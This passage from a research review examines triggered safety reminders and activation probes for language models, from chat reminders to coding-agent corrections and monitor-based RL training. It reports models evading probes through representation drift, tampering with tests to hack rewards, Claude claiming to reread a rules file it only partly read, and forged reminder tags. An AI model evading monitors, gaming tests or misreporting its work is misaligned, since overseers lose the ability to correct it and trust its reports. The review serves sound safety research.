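The wording and timing of the reminders also mattered. "Wait, think again" failed to make the next steps safe, perhaps because it gives the model nothing specific to look for. Reminders inserted in the first one to three steps usually kept the rest of the answer safe.

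When Ghosal and colleagues made the trigger stricter by raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points in two models, with little further gain in safety. MathVista contains few questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, so these results don't show how often the reminder would cause a needless refusal.

In the researchers' published examples, the inserted reminder led the model to refuse, so the user got no more help than if the response had been blocked.

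Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, used a trigger based on the model's confidence. They calculated the entropy of the next-token probabilities at the end of each line,

H = −Σ p · ln p,

which is low when the model strongly favours one token. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.33, while ten equally likely tokens give 2.30. When the entropy fell below a threshold, the system inserted a question about safety. The researchers reasoned that a confident model has settled on a course and is unlikely to question it without help.

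On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the reminders raised the share of safe answers from 45.0% to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1 7B and from 57.5% to 95.0% for the 8B version. The trigger fires when entropy is low, which is not a sign of danger, so it also fires on harmless reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence that the reminder works than that the trigger can detect harmful text.

*ReasoningGuard* (2025) uses an internal signal to decide where to insert a safety reminder, but not whether the model needs one. It places the reminder after the token that receives the most attention from the text that follows, then keeps the continuation that attends most to the reminder.

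### Relying on the model to refuse

*Any-Depth Alignment* makes the closest comparison between inserted text and a probe that stops the answer. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer and inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the system ends the answer if they contain a refusal. In the other, the system uses a linear probe on the activations at the marker to determine whether to stop.

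Probes that read the inserted marker classified over 99.5% of validation examples correctly, and consistently detected danger better than probes that read the last word of the answer. Designers of interjection systems could also insert a short marker to get a clearer reading before deciding whether to add a message.

The text version and the stop both worked well on models with strong safety training. The text version raised refusal rates above 95% for most of these models, even after long harmful openings. It did worse on a DeepSeek model, which often failed to refuse even when its activations indicated harm. The probe still stopped nearly 100% of that model's harmful answers, and Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report almost no needless refusals on ordinary tests. As with mathematical errors, a model can represent a problem internally without acting on it, and a stop works without relying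 on the model to act.

Long contexts make a model's own refusals less predictable. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the main text.

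These changes don't translate directly into changes in harm. Grok's performance on harmless tasks also collapsed, so it may have been unable to complete the harmful ones it no longer refused. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution. Agents also sometimes refused only after using a tool, when they might already have done damage.

A safety reminder could have the same problem in long contexts, because it relies on the model to refuse. A probe that stops the answer doesn't depend on the model refusing, although long contexts can also make probes less accurate.

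### The expected cost of correcting and stopping

Whether to correct or stop depends on how often a correction works and on the damage when it fails. Let p be the chance that an alarm is right, s the share of real problems that a correction fixes, H the cost of leaving a real problem in place, and c the cost of a needless correction. The expected cost of correcting is

p·(1 − s)·H + (1 − p)·c.

If stopping costs L₁ when the problem is real and L₀ when it isn't, the expected cost of stopping is

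p·L₁ + (1 − p)·L₀.

The next table applies this to a wrong date in a biography and a dangerous request. The costs are invented, but some of the rates come from experiments. For the biography, p is the trigger's precision and s is the share of caught errors that were fixed or retracted, both from Prasad and colleagues' test. For the dangerous request, s is the reduction in successful attacks that Ghosal and colleagues achieved, and p is low because such requests are rare.

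| | Wrong date | Dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is right (p) | 85% | 10% |
| Real problems that a correction fixes (s) | 58% | 88% |
| Cost of leaving a real problem (H) | 10 | 10,000 |
| Cost of a needless correction (c) | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of stopping when the problem is real (L₁) | 50 | 0 |
| Cost of stopping after a false alarm (L₀) | 50 | 50 |
| **Expected cost of doing nothing (p·H)** | 8.5 | 1,000 |
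| **Expected cost of correcting** | 5.1 | 121.8 |
| **Expected cost of stopping** | 50 | 45 |

For the biography, correcting does the least harm overall, even though it fails 42% of the time. If the model stops, the reader loses the whole biography, even when the date is right. Stopping would be better only if one wrong date did nearly three times as much harm as losing the entire answer.

For the dangerous request, stopping does the least harm overall, even though nine out of ten alarms are false. A correction would have to work about 96% of the time to match it. Stopping a truly dangerous answer also loses nothing of value, because nobody should have received it.

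The comparison probably understates the case for stopping dangerous answers. A retraction lets a reader ignore a wrong date, but a warning after instructions for making a weapon doesn't remove the instructions. Someone seeking those instructions can also try again. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt from the Llama model with the reset token, 2.8% of the answers were unsafe, but when they sampled ten, 16% of prompts produced at least one unsafe answer.

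### Correcting first, then stopping

A system can vary its response to an alarm according to the probe's score. If that score is a reliable probability, the same formulas give two thresholds. With the losses for the dangerous request, doing nothing is best when the chance of danger is below about 0.02%, inserting a reminder is best between about 0.02% and 4%, and stopping the answer is best above about 4%.

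It could also correct first and stop if the probe fires again. Suppose that, after a needless reminder, the probe fires again 20% of the time. If r is the share of failed corrections that the second check catches, the expected cost for the dangerous request is

0.1 × 0.12 × (1 − r) × 10,000 + 0.9 × (2 + 0.2 × 50) = 120 × (1 − r) + 10.8.

If the second check catches 90% of failed corrections, the loss is 22.8, about half the loss from stopping immediately. If it catches only 50%, the loss is 70.8, so stopping immediately would be better. The two options break even at a catch rate of about 72%. The calculation assumes that the system holds back the flagged text until the second check.

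That second check may be less reliable than the first. Goel and colleagues' probe often stopped firing while the answer stayed wrong, and Prasad and colleagues' probe sometimes fired again right after an interjection. A system that counted these repeat alarms could stop an answer it had already corrected.

Several systems for agents use graded responses, but their guards inspect proposed actions instead of activations. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guard model blocks an unsafe or irrelevant action and explains why, and the agent proposes another. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limits these retries. Once the agent reaches the limit, the system blocks the action permanently and alerts a person.

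Feedback also makes false alarms less harmful, because an agent that can try again may still finish the task. *StepGuard* (2026) blocks unsafe actions and asks the agent to reflect. In about a fifth of its false alarms, it mistook problems such as inefficient planning for danger.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar arrangement in its auto mode. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the mode as the default for several subscription plans from August 2026. A classifier checks actions before the agent carries them out. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, after the classifier blocks 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user to approve each action. If no user is present, repeated blocks end the session.

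For factual errors, the last resort should usually be milder than a refusal. A system that kept flagging the same biography could stop adding corrections and mark the whole answer as unreliable, or start again without the faulty text. That might help with the small share of answers in Prasad and colleagues' study that alternated between making claims and retracting them.

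## What happened when chatbots and coding agents were given triggered reminders?

Companies already insert triggered messages into chatbots and coding agents that the public or their own engineers use every day. The published descriptions don't mention triggers that read a model's activations, so these systems are comparable to activation-triggered interjections only in the text they insert. But they provide evidence, which laboratory tests lack, of how people react when the model they are talking to receives messages from someone else.

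The simplest triggers are fixed rules. Software from Pydantic, which makes tools for AI developers, can insert a message such as "Stay focused on the original request" at every fifth request to the model. Vectara's agent platform adds a reminder whenever the user sends a message or a tool returns a result. OpenDev, the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, gets a reminder just before a decision it is likely to get wrong, such as ending a task too early. If a reminder has reached its limit and the agent does not respond to it, the system accepts the agent's choice.

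### Wink and Meta's coding agents

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects the coding agents used by thousands of developers at Meta. To measure how often the agents misbehaved, the researchers first had language models classify about 43,000 runs from five weeks of ordinary use. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16.0% of runs, kept making faulty tool calls in 14.0%, made changes nobody had asked for in 6.6% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. Some runs had more than one problem, and 29.2% had at least one.

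Newer models still had these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% vs. 18.7% of runs), but it got stuck in loops more often (3.6% vs. 2.2%).

Wink's trigger is a language model that reads the transcript at fixed intervals, such as every five steps. It runs in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait. When it finds a problem, Wink adds a message to the agent's conversation listing what the agent should and shouldn't do. The message is inside tags labelled "system-reminder", and the developer doesn't see it. In one run, a developer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code itself instead. After Wink added a message telling it to use the tool, the agent acknowledged the instruction and finished the review.

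A separate language model judged whether agents recovered. It counted a run as recovered if the agent made clear progress over the next 15 steps without repeating the problem.

| Problem | Recovered, runs with one message | Recovered, runs with several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Loops and other reasoning problems | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Faulty tool calls | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| Departing from the user's request | 87.8% | 78.5% |
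| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

The 90.9% recovery rate makes the messages look more effective than they are, because a run is more likely to need only one message if the first one works. Across all 10,554 runs in both groups, the recovery rate was 85%. When the researchers checked a few dozen verdicts by hand, about 86% of those marked as recovered were correct. There was no comparison group, so the rates don't show how many agents would have recovered without a message. Nanda and colleagues saw some agents recover on their own when a message arrived late.

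Two other tests did have comparison groups. In the first, Wink checked all the runs for problems but sent corrective messages in only some of them. It found a problem in 18.6% of checks in runs without messages and 15.1% of checks in runs with them. A message can only prevent problems that come after the one that triggers it, so even perfect messages would not have brought the rate to zero. The statistical test treated all the checks as independent, although each run contributed about five, so the result is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

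The second was a live trial in which Meta turned Wink on for half of its traffic for 15 days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, or about 22 fewer failures per 10,000 calls. Agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. Sessions were also 4.3% shorter, but that difference could be due to chance.

These gains are real but much smaller than the recovery rates might suggest, partly because most runs had no detected problem to correct. The trial's reported results also don't show whether the agents completed more tasks or wrote better code, so they are hard to compare with the controlled tests in which appended warnings usually lowered agents' success rates. Wink may be less harmful than those warnings because it responds to problems already visible in the transcript, such as a third identical tool call, and tells the agent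 what to do instead.

Agents failed to recover most often because they ignored the message, which happened in 37% of the failed runs the researchers examined. In another 22%, the agent ended the task too early. When an agent had departed from the user's request, a message sometimes led it to stop and ask the user what to do, which was often justified but gave the user more work.

### Reminders and warnings to Claude

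Anthropic publishes the system prompts that open conversations in its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company may add a reminder or warning to Claude's context when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. The prompt lists six of these: an image reminder, a cyber warning, a system warning, an ethics reminder, an intellectual property reminder and a long-conversation reminder. It does not specify which condition triggers each one or what the classifiers take as input.

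An earlier description, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), suggests that at least some of these classifiers read text. The classifiers it describes are Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular kinds of misuse. If one detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt. Anthropic calls this "response steering", but it changes the text in the context, not the activations. Anthropic also uses an activation probe to help detect requests about dangerous weapons, but that system blocks answers instead of adding text.

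Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two kinds of triggered message that Claude Code receives in this mode. A classifier scans web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injections, instructions planted by an attacker to take control of the agent. If a result looks suspicious, the system adds a warning next to it and reminds the agent to focus on what the user asked for. Anthropic calls this classifier a "prompt-injection probe" but does not say whether it reads activations, so it may be an ordinary text classifier. When a second classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the other message, an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to try to get around the block.

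### The long-conversation reminder

The long-conversation reminder has attracted the most complaints. Anthropic introduced it because Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations", according to the 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's *System prompts*. Anthropic added the reminder to the end of the user's message, and Claude was supposed to follow it if relevant and otherwise continue normally.

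The reminder told Claude not to open with praise, to examine users' ideas critically, and to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality. The published prompt for Sonnet 4.5 already had almost the same instruction about mental health, so at least part of the reminder was not new. Users may have been reacting to its position and timing as well as its content.

Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, complains that users could read the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning and then see its tone change from friendly to critical. He compares this to a diner overhearing a manager tell the waiter to stop being friendly and look for signs of trouble. He also quotes a user whose long conversations with Claude all turned into discussions of the reminder. The article is a strongly worded opinion piece and does not measure how common these experiences were.

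In Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a user who treats Claude as a companion describes an emotional conversation at 3 a.m. in September 2025. Claude abruptly dropped the character it had been playing, suggested that the user's attachment to it might be delusional, and recommended professional help. The user found this harmful. It's unclear from the account whether the reminder caused the change or whether Claude's concern was justified.

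A probe could make such a reminder more selective than a rule based on length. But serious mental health problems affect a small share of conversations, so most alarms could be false even with a good probe. A false alarm also does more harm here than in arithmetic, where the model only repeats a sum. A user who learns that the system has flagged them as possibly delusional may stop trusting the chatbot.

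Rivasseau (2025), in *LLM Reinforcement in Context*, draws the opposite conclusion from the complaints. He dates the reminder to a test in September and October 2025 and argues that users were annoyed because it worked: it kept pulling Claude back to its standard personality. He proposes inserting similar text at regular intervals in long inputs and in a model's reasoning. If the system prompt has s_p tokens, the whole context has l tokens, and the system inserts a reminder of s_i tokens every t tokens, the share of the context taken up by the developer's instructions is

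s_p / l + s_i / t.

With a 2,000-token system prompt and no reminders, this share is 1% in a 200,000-token context and shrinks as the context grows. Adding a 100-token reminder every 2,000 tokens raises it to 6% and keeps it from falling below 5%, however long the context gets.

But a larger share of the text doesn't guarantee more influence over the model, and Rivasseau did not run an experiment. He also acknowledges that frequent reminders could make a model worse at its main task. The complaints are reasonable evidence that the reminder changed Claude's tone, but they don't show that it made conversations safer. People who noticed no problem, or who benefited, had less reason to write about it.

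Anthropic's November 2026 prompt still lists the long-conversation reminder, so the company has not abandoned the idea. Codependent AI reports, based on other users' accounts, that Anthropic made the reminder much gentler after a petition in late 2025.

### Who the message seems to come from

The role assigned to an inserted message affects who the model treats as its author. OpenDev's developers first put their reminders in the system role, which marks text as coming from the application's developer. They switched to the user role because the agent followed the reminders noticeably more often there. They suggest that after 40 turns, another system message doesn't stand out from earlier instructions, which have already lost some of their influence on the model.

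The drawback to this improvement is that the model may treat the developer's words as the user's. A user who asks for feedback on a story could get a colder answer because of a request for criticism they never made. If the model replies to the inserted text directly, the user sees the reply but not the text that prompted it. Something similar happens in Wink when a coding agent acknowledges a correction that the developer using it cannot see.

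Putting genuine reminders in the user's message also makes them easier to forge, because a user can type the same tags and claim that the text comes from Anthropic. The published prompts deal with this by telling Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions or ask it to act against its values, and that it should be cautious about tagged text that does.

This rule protects against the most dangerous forgeries without requiring Claude to identify the sender, but it doesn't protect against forged reminders that make Claude stricter. If someone got such a reminder into another person's conversation, for example through a document that person pasted, Claude might refuse needlessly or change its tone without explanation. A model that has learned to distrust tagged text may also ignore a genuine warning. Text inserted into the model's own answer, as in Prasad and colleagues' system,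 is harder to forge in an ordinary chat because the user can't write there.

### A reminder that Claude denied

Models can also be unreliable when telling users whether they have received a reminder. In May 2026, one user of Claude Opus 4.7 reported sending it "How are you?" written backwards. Claude's displayed reasoning mentioned that an ethics reminder seemed to have triggered automatically. When the user asked about this, Claude replied that there was no such reminder, and later suggested that it had made the reminder up. In another exchange, its reasoning implied that the reminder included an instruction not to let users know about it.

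Claude may have received a reminder and concealed it. Or the software may have removed the reminder after one turn, so Claude could no longer see it when the user asked. There may also never have been a reminder. The user saw the fact that Claude raised the subject first as evidence that the reminder was real. But the prompt for Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists "ethics_reminder" among the possible reminders, so Claude could have picked up the phrase there. The user had not tried to reproduce the result under controlled conditions and acknowledged that Claude might have invented the reminder.

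Asking a model is a poor way to find out what text a system has inserted. Published prompts are more reliable but incomplete. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks changes to these prompts, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, and its answer included rules that were not in the published prompt. Claude attributed them to extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). That explanation also came from the model, although the rules were detailed enough to suggest that they came from an existing text.

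### Hidden or visible

Fitzgerald proposes hiding reminders from users or, preferably, replacing them with better training. But hiding an intervention can cause more anger than showing it. In June 2026, users discovered from a technical document that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, and the user would see a notice each time. The reports don't establish whether the hidden version worked by inserting text.

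Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can test a visible one repeatedly to find its weaknesses, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. The company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. The same trade-off applies to interjections, because a user who sees them all can learn what triggers them.

The two complaints can be reconciled. Fitzgerald objected to reading instructions that treated him as a possible problem, while Fable's users objected to not knowing that the system had changed their answers. A short notice saying that the system had added a message and why would address the second complaint without showing users a page of instructions written for the model. It would also tell them that a sudden change of tone was not a response to something they had said.

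## Do models come to depend on interjections, or learn to get around them?

A model with fixed weights can respond to interjections differently as a conversation goes on, but it cannot develop a lasting dependence on them or a lasting way around them without more training. It could come to depend on interjections if developers train it on text that contains them, and it could learn to get around them if the probe affects the reward in training.

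The evidence for evasion is much stronger than the evidence for dependence. Researchers have trained models against probes and measured how the probes failed, while dependence is mostly inferred from experiments on instructions in training prompts.

### Repeated reminders in one session

*Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, an undated post, describes its author's setup, in which software occasionally ordered Claude to reread a file of coding rules and then state that it had done so. In one conversation, Claude made the statement each time but opened only part of the file. Its successive readings covered 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines.

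When the user asked about this, Claude traced the first partial reading to a moment when the reminder had fired twice in a row. That explanation may be wrong, since models are unreliable when they describe their own behaviour. The user also did not show that Claude's code got worse. The post's example of a recipe that ignores a peanut allergy was a thought experiment, as a commenter pointed out. Some commenters thought Claude had sensibly ignored an unexplained order, while others thought it had failed to follow instructions.

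The model could satisfy the order by writing that it had done the action, without doing it. If the interjection states the relevant rule instead, the model doesn't have to look it up, so it can't cut the reading short, although it can still ignore the rule. A minimum gap between interjections would also prevent two identical reminders in quick succession.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) provides controlled evidence that corrective messages can fail when a mistake recurs. It studied agents built on small models that kept making a tool call they had just seen fail. Each failure made another repetition more likely, even though a corrective message followed it. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. The study attributes the problem to the wording of the failed call, which stays in the context. Quoting the call back to the model made repetition slightly more likely.

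The result suggests that, for small models, an interjection should identify a mistake without repeating it. For example, "The year of the merger decision is wrong" might work better than a sentence that includes the wrong year. Larger models may behave differently.

Giving an instruction only once doesn't solve the problem either. In a ten-turn test in *DIAL* (2026), two methods that stated an instruction only in the first turn scored 0.14 and 0.20 for following it on the last turn, compared with 0.16 for a model with no instruction. DIAL itself, which steers activations at every token, also weakened, from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* follows a middle course. It gets short reminders that only reinforce instructions it already has, rather than the whole system prompt again every few turns.

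Meta's coding agents recovered less often in runs with several corrective messages than in runs with one, but harder runs also get more messages. A better test would be to take conversations in which the probe has just fired for the fifth time and delete the first four interjections from half of them. If the fifth interjection worked better in the shortened conversations, the earlier ones had probably weakened it.

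### A test for dependence

A model depends on interjections if, without them, it does worse than a similar model that never had them. A drop in performance when the system is turned off isn't enough to show dependence, because turning off any useful system would cause a drop.

By this test, the trained model in Prasad and colleagues' experiment benefited from interjections but did not depend on them. Without them, it still wrote fewer false claims than the original model (15.8 per answer, against 17.5).

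This is only a partial test because Prasad and colleagues did not train the model on long answers that already contained interjections. Training on such answers is more likely to create a dependence. A full test would also need a comparison model trained equally on the same answers without the interjections. Otherwise, general improvements from the training could hide a dependence.

### Why good behaviour could attach to an interjection

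Suppose developers fine-tune a model on transcripts in which an error is followed by an interjection and then a careful correction. Training makes each token more likely given the text before it. For a token with probability p, the loss is −ln p, and the gradient with respect to the token's logit is proportional to 1 − p.

If the interjection raises the probability of the correction's first token from 0.2 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.8 to 0.1. The model then has little left to learn, and what it learns applies most directly to contexts that contain the interjection. By this reasoning, the more effective an interjection is, the less a model would learn from it about correcting itself unprompted.

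Researchers already use a similar effect to limit what models learn from flawed data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added instructions to training prompts that asked for an unwanted behaviour, then tested the models without those instructions. For example, they trained a model on programs that passed only the visible test, using prompts that asked for such programs. That model cheated less than one trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts.

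The method also worked against flattery in mathematics, toxic replies, and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour were much less effective, so the change of prompt alone did not explain the results. The more strongly an instruction produced the behaviour before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five tests. In the fifth, the comparison was impossible because none of the instructions produced the behaviour before training.

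*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, describes a model trained on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to the training prompts, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English when that line was absent. Training with an interjection such as "check that claim" could have the same effect on checking, and the model might learn to check only when told to.

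This step from unwanted habits to good ones is an inference, and correction may not behave like a habit. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, inoculation rarely led models to genuinely correct users' false claims. To correct a claim, a model has to stop agreeing with the wrong answer and also produce the right one.

In other experiments, good behaviour became tied to training prompts. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) trained models on pairs of traits, one wanted and one unwanted. In two pairs, training with a single fixed inoculation prompt suppressed almost all of the wanted trait when the researchers tested the model without the prompt. Even irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about a chemical element, sometimes suppressed traits this way.

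The results varied a great deal. In another of Riché and Warncke's seven set-ups, irrelevant prompts made the traits appear more widely. They used only one training run for each result, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Still, their findings suggest that a stock phrase such as "Wait, let me double check" could become a cue for everything that usually follows it, including habits the phrase doesn't mention.

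### When models respond to the form of a message

A model may also learn to respond more to the form of an inserted message than to its meaning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Inoculation prompts prevented the harmful behaviour from appearing in ordinary tests, but it returned when a prompt resembled the training prompt, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning.

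*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up word in the training prompts to try to confine bad behaviour to certain contexts. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often still brought out the behaviour, though the effect varied widely in strength between training runs. Interjections could have a similar problem. If a model learned that "actually, let me check" always comes before a retraction, it might retract even true claims whenever it read those words.

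Two findings suggest the link might be weaker for interjections. Dubiński and colleagues found less conditional misbehaviour when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning, and transcripts from an interjection system could have both features. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that relevant prompts reduced broad misbehaviour more than placebo prompts did, and that some of the protection remained when the prompt was present during testing. The models in that study were therefore not simply reacting to whether a phrase was present.

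Testing in only one context can hide this kind of learning. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers. The trained model gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code format. A developer who tests a model only with its interjection system switched on could similarly miss that the model depends on it.

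### Removing the inserted text before training

The most direct remedy is to generate text with interjections and delete them before training, so that the model learns to produce the improved continuation without them. Riché and Warncke similarly prompted a model to show certain traits, then trained it on the answers with a different prompt or none, which they call trait distillation.

This remedy can only pass on what the prompted model did. When Riché and Warncke asked for playful answers in French, the model used French only about three-quarters of the time. If an interjection led to a good correction in 12% of cases, most of the continuations would be poor training material, and developers would have to select the good ones.

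Deleting the interjection also leaves the original error in the transcript, so training on the whole text would teach the model to make the error as well as correct it. Developers can exclude the faulty tokens from the training loss, which teaches the model to correct the error after making it, or rewrite the passage to be right from the start, which teaches the model to avoid the error.

A related approach in reinforcement learning changes the prompt between generating a response and training on it. Wichers and colleagues proposed having a model respond to ordinary prompts, then training it as if those prompts had requested bad behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes recontextualization as a reinforcement-learning method based on a related idea. An interjection system could make the opposite change, generating responses with a helpful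 message and then training the model as if the message had not been there.

Developers could also keep the interjections and train the model to write them itself. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning on examples of self-correction made models correct or restart their answers more often. Training only on the text after the interjection teaches the model how to respond to the message, while training on the interjection as well may teach it to produce the message without a probe. That would be a sensible goal, provided that the model doesn't also learn to interrupt correct answers.

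Mixing in examples without the inoculation prompt can also help. Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose using a small set of clean examples that show the wanted behaviour under varied ordinary prompts, while the other examples keep the inoculation prompt. The clean examples were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. On average across six pairs of traits, the models kept more of the wanted behaviour and showed less of the unwanted behaviour than with ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation prompt still attached helped less, so the ordinary prompts contributed to the benefit.

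The equivalent for interjections would be to include good answers that needed no interruption. Choosing answers because the probe didn't fire would be risky. Prasad and colleagues' trigger missed 44% of false claims, so many answers that never set it off would still contain errors. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that the unwanted behaviour increased substantially when flawed examples got into the clean set, while unnecessarily inoculating clean examples did little damage.

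Varying the wording of interjections may also weaken the link. When Riché and Warncke replaced one fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases, models recovered much of the wanted behaviour. The unwanted behaviour also increased in most of their set-ups, but this matters less if everything after an interjection is worth learning.

### Penalising a model when the probe fires

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) let a probe directly affect the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, in three environments, each with a loophole. The model could earn reward by tampering with tests in programming, agreeing with patients' wrong guesses in medical chat, or inventing details in biographies. They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds. They did not insert any text, so their study shares only the trigger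 with activation-triggered interjections.

The simplest defence was to subtract a penalty when a probe fired. In the programming environment, most runs with this penalty still ended in reward hacking, and the models became slightly worse at solving problems than before training. Most runs also ended in reward hacking when a language model was the judge.

The reward calculation explains part of the failure. A program earned 0.5 for being valid code and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty was also 3. If the probe has recall r and false-alarm rate f, and honest attempts succeed with probability s, the expected rewards are

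hacking: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f.

Hacking earns more than an honest attempt unless recall minus the false alarm rate (r − f) is greater than 1 − s. With the researchers' figure of 35% for s, r − f has to exceed 0.65. A monitor that is right 90% of the time meets this condition, because 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With that monitor, hacking is worth 0.8 and an honest attempt is worth 1.25.

The actual programming probe had a recall of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 9.6% on held-out examples from that environment, a difference of only 0.41. At those rates, hacking would earn about 1.97 and an honest attempt 1.26, so the model could gain by hacking even if it never learned to evade the probe.

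The calculation leaves out how a monitor's errors are distributed. Wong and colleagues also simulated a monitor that was right 70% of the time, with a difference of 0.4, almost the same as the probe's. The simulated monitor did at least as well as the real ones because the model could not learn a pattern in its random errors.

Real probes make systematic errors, and in every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks of a kind that the probe already tended to miss. Later, the model's activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score. The researchers measured this representation drift by applying the probe to the same text in the original and trained models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was lower in the trained model by an average of 0.24. With a drop of that size, a response that scored 0.70 in the original model would score 0.46 in the trained one, which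 is below many thresholds.

Training with one monitor can also make other monitors less accurate. When one judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in that training fell by 30 to 34%. If a system uses a second model to check a probe's alarms, that model may therefore not remain reliable after training.

### Dropping flagged responses instead

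Wong and colleagues tried removing flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. When they used probes to flag responses, this prevented the measured representation drift, but models still learned hacks that the probe missed.

This is because training compares each response's score with its group's average, as in Prasad and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a group contains a failed honest attempt (0.5), a successful honest attempt (3.5), a hack that the probe misses (3.5) and a hack that it flags (3.5 before the penalty).

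| Response | Penalty: reward | Penalty: difference from average | Dropping: difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed honest attempt | 0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Successful honest attempt | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Missed hack | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1 |
| Flagged hack | 0.5 | −1.5 | not used |

With the penalty, the two hacks' rewards differ only because of the probe, so training directly favours whatever lowers the probe score. Dropping the flagged hack removes that comparison, but training still reinforces the missed hack as much as the honest success, so the model can still learn to cheat.

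Another weakness of dropping responses is that the model never learns that the discarded behaviour was bad. Even when the researchers used the true labels to drop every successful hack, four of ten runs ended in hacking. The training still included failed attempts to hack and correct solutions that also tampered with the tests.

Increasing the probe-based penalty in the reward reduced hacking but tended to increase representation drift. When the penalty was doubled and scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with the model producing useless answers that avoided the penalty.

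False alarms alone can also lead a model to trigger a probe less often. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never began hacking, but the probe initially fired on about 60% of its responses. By the end of training, the probe had almost stopped firing, and its average score had fallen by 0.2. The change made the probe more accurate on those responses, since every alarm had been false. But it might also make the probe miss real problems later, and a developer who looked only at the number of alarms would not notice.

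### Results of better designs

Wong and colleagues then combined several changes in the other two environments. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also dropped responses flagged by probes and used a more capable language model as the judge. The table gives the reported change in hacking compared with no monitor.

| Environment | Monitor | Simple penalty | Improved design |
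|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | no reduction | −22.4% |
| Medical chat | Language model judge | some reduction | −23.2% |
| Biographies | Probe | no reduction | −9% |
| Biographies | Language model judge | no reduction | −86.2% |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe version lost 1.2% in performance, and the judge version lost none.

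Easier problems help because they raise s, the chance that an honest attempt earns the reward. In the reward calculation, a higher s reduces how far a monitor's recall must exceed its false-alarm rate. Even without a monitor, only 60% of programming runs on the easiest set of problems ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hardest.

The biography results matter most for interjections that correct facts. After training with the improved judge, the reference text supported 32% of the model's claims, compared with 23% before training and 11% after training with no monitor. Training with the improved probe also gave 11%. The probe had caught 68% of bad biographies in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training, so a probe that looks adequate before training can miss most of the bad outputs the model later learns to write.

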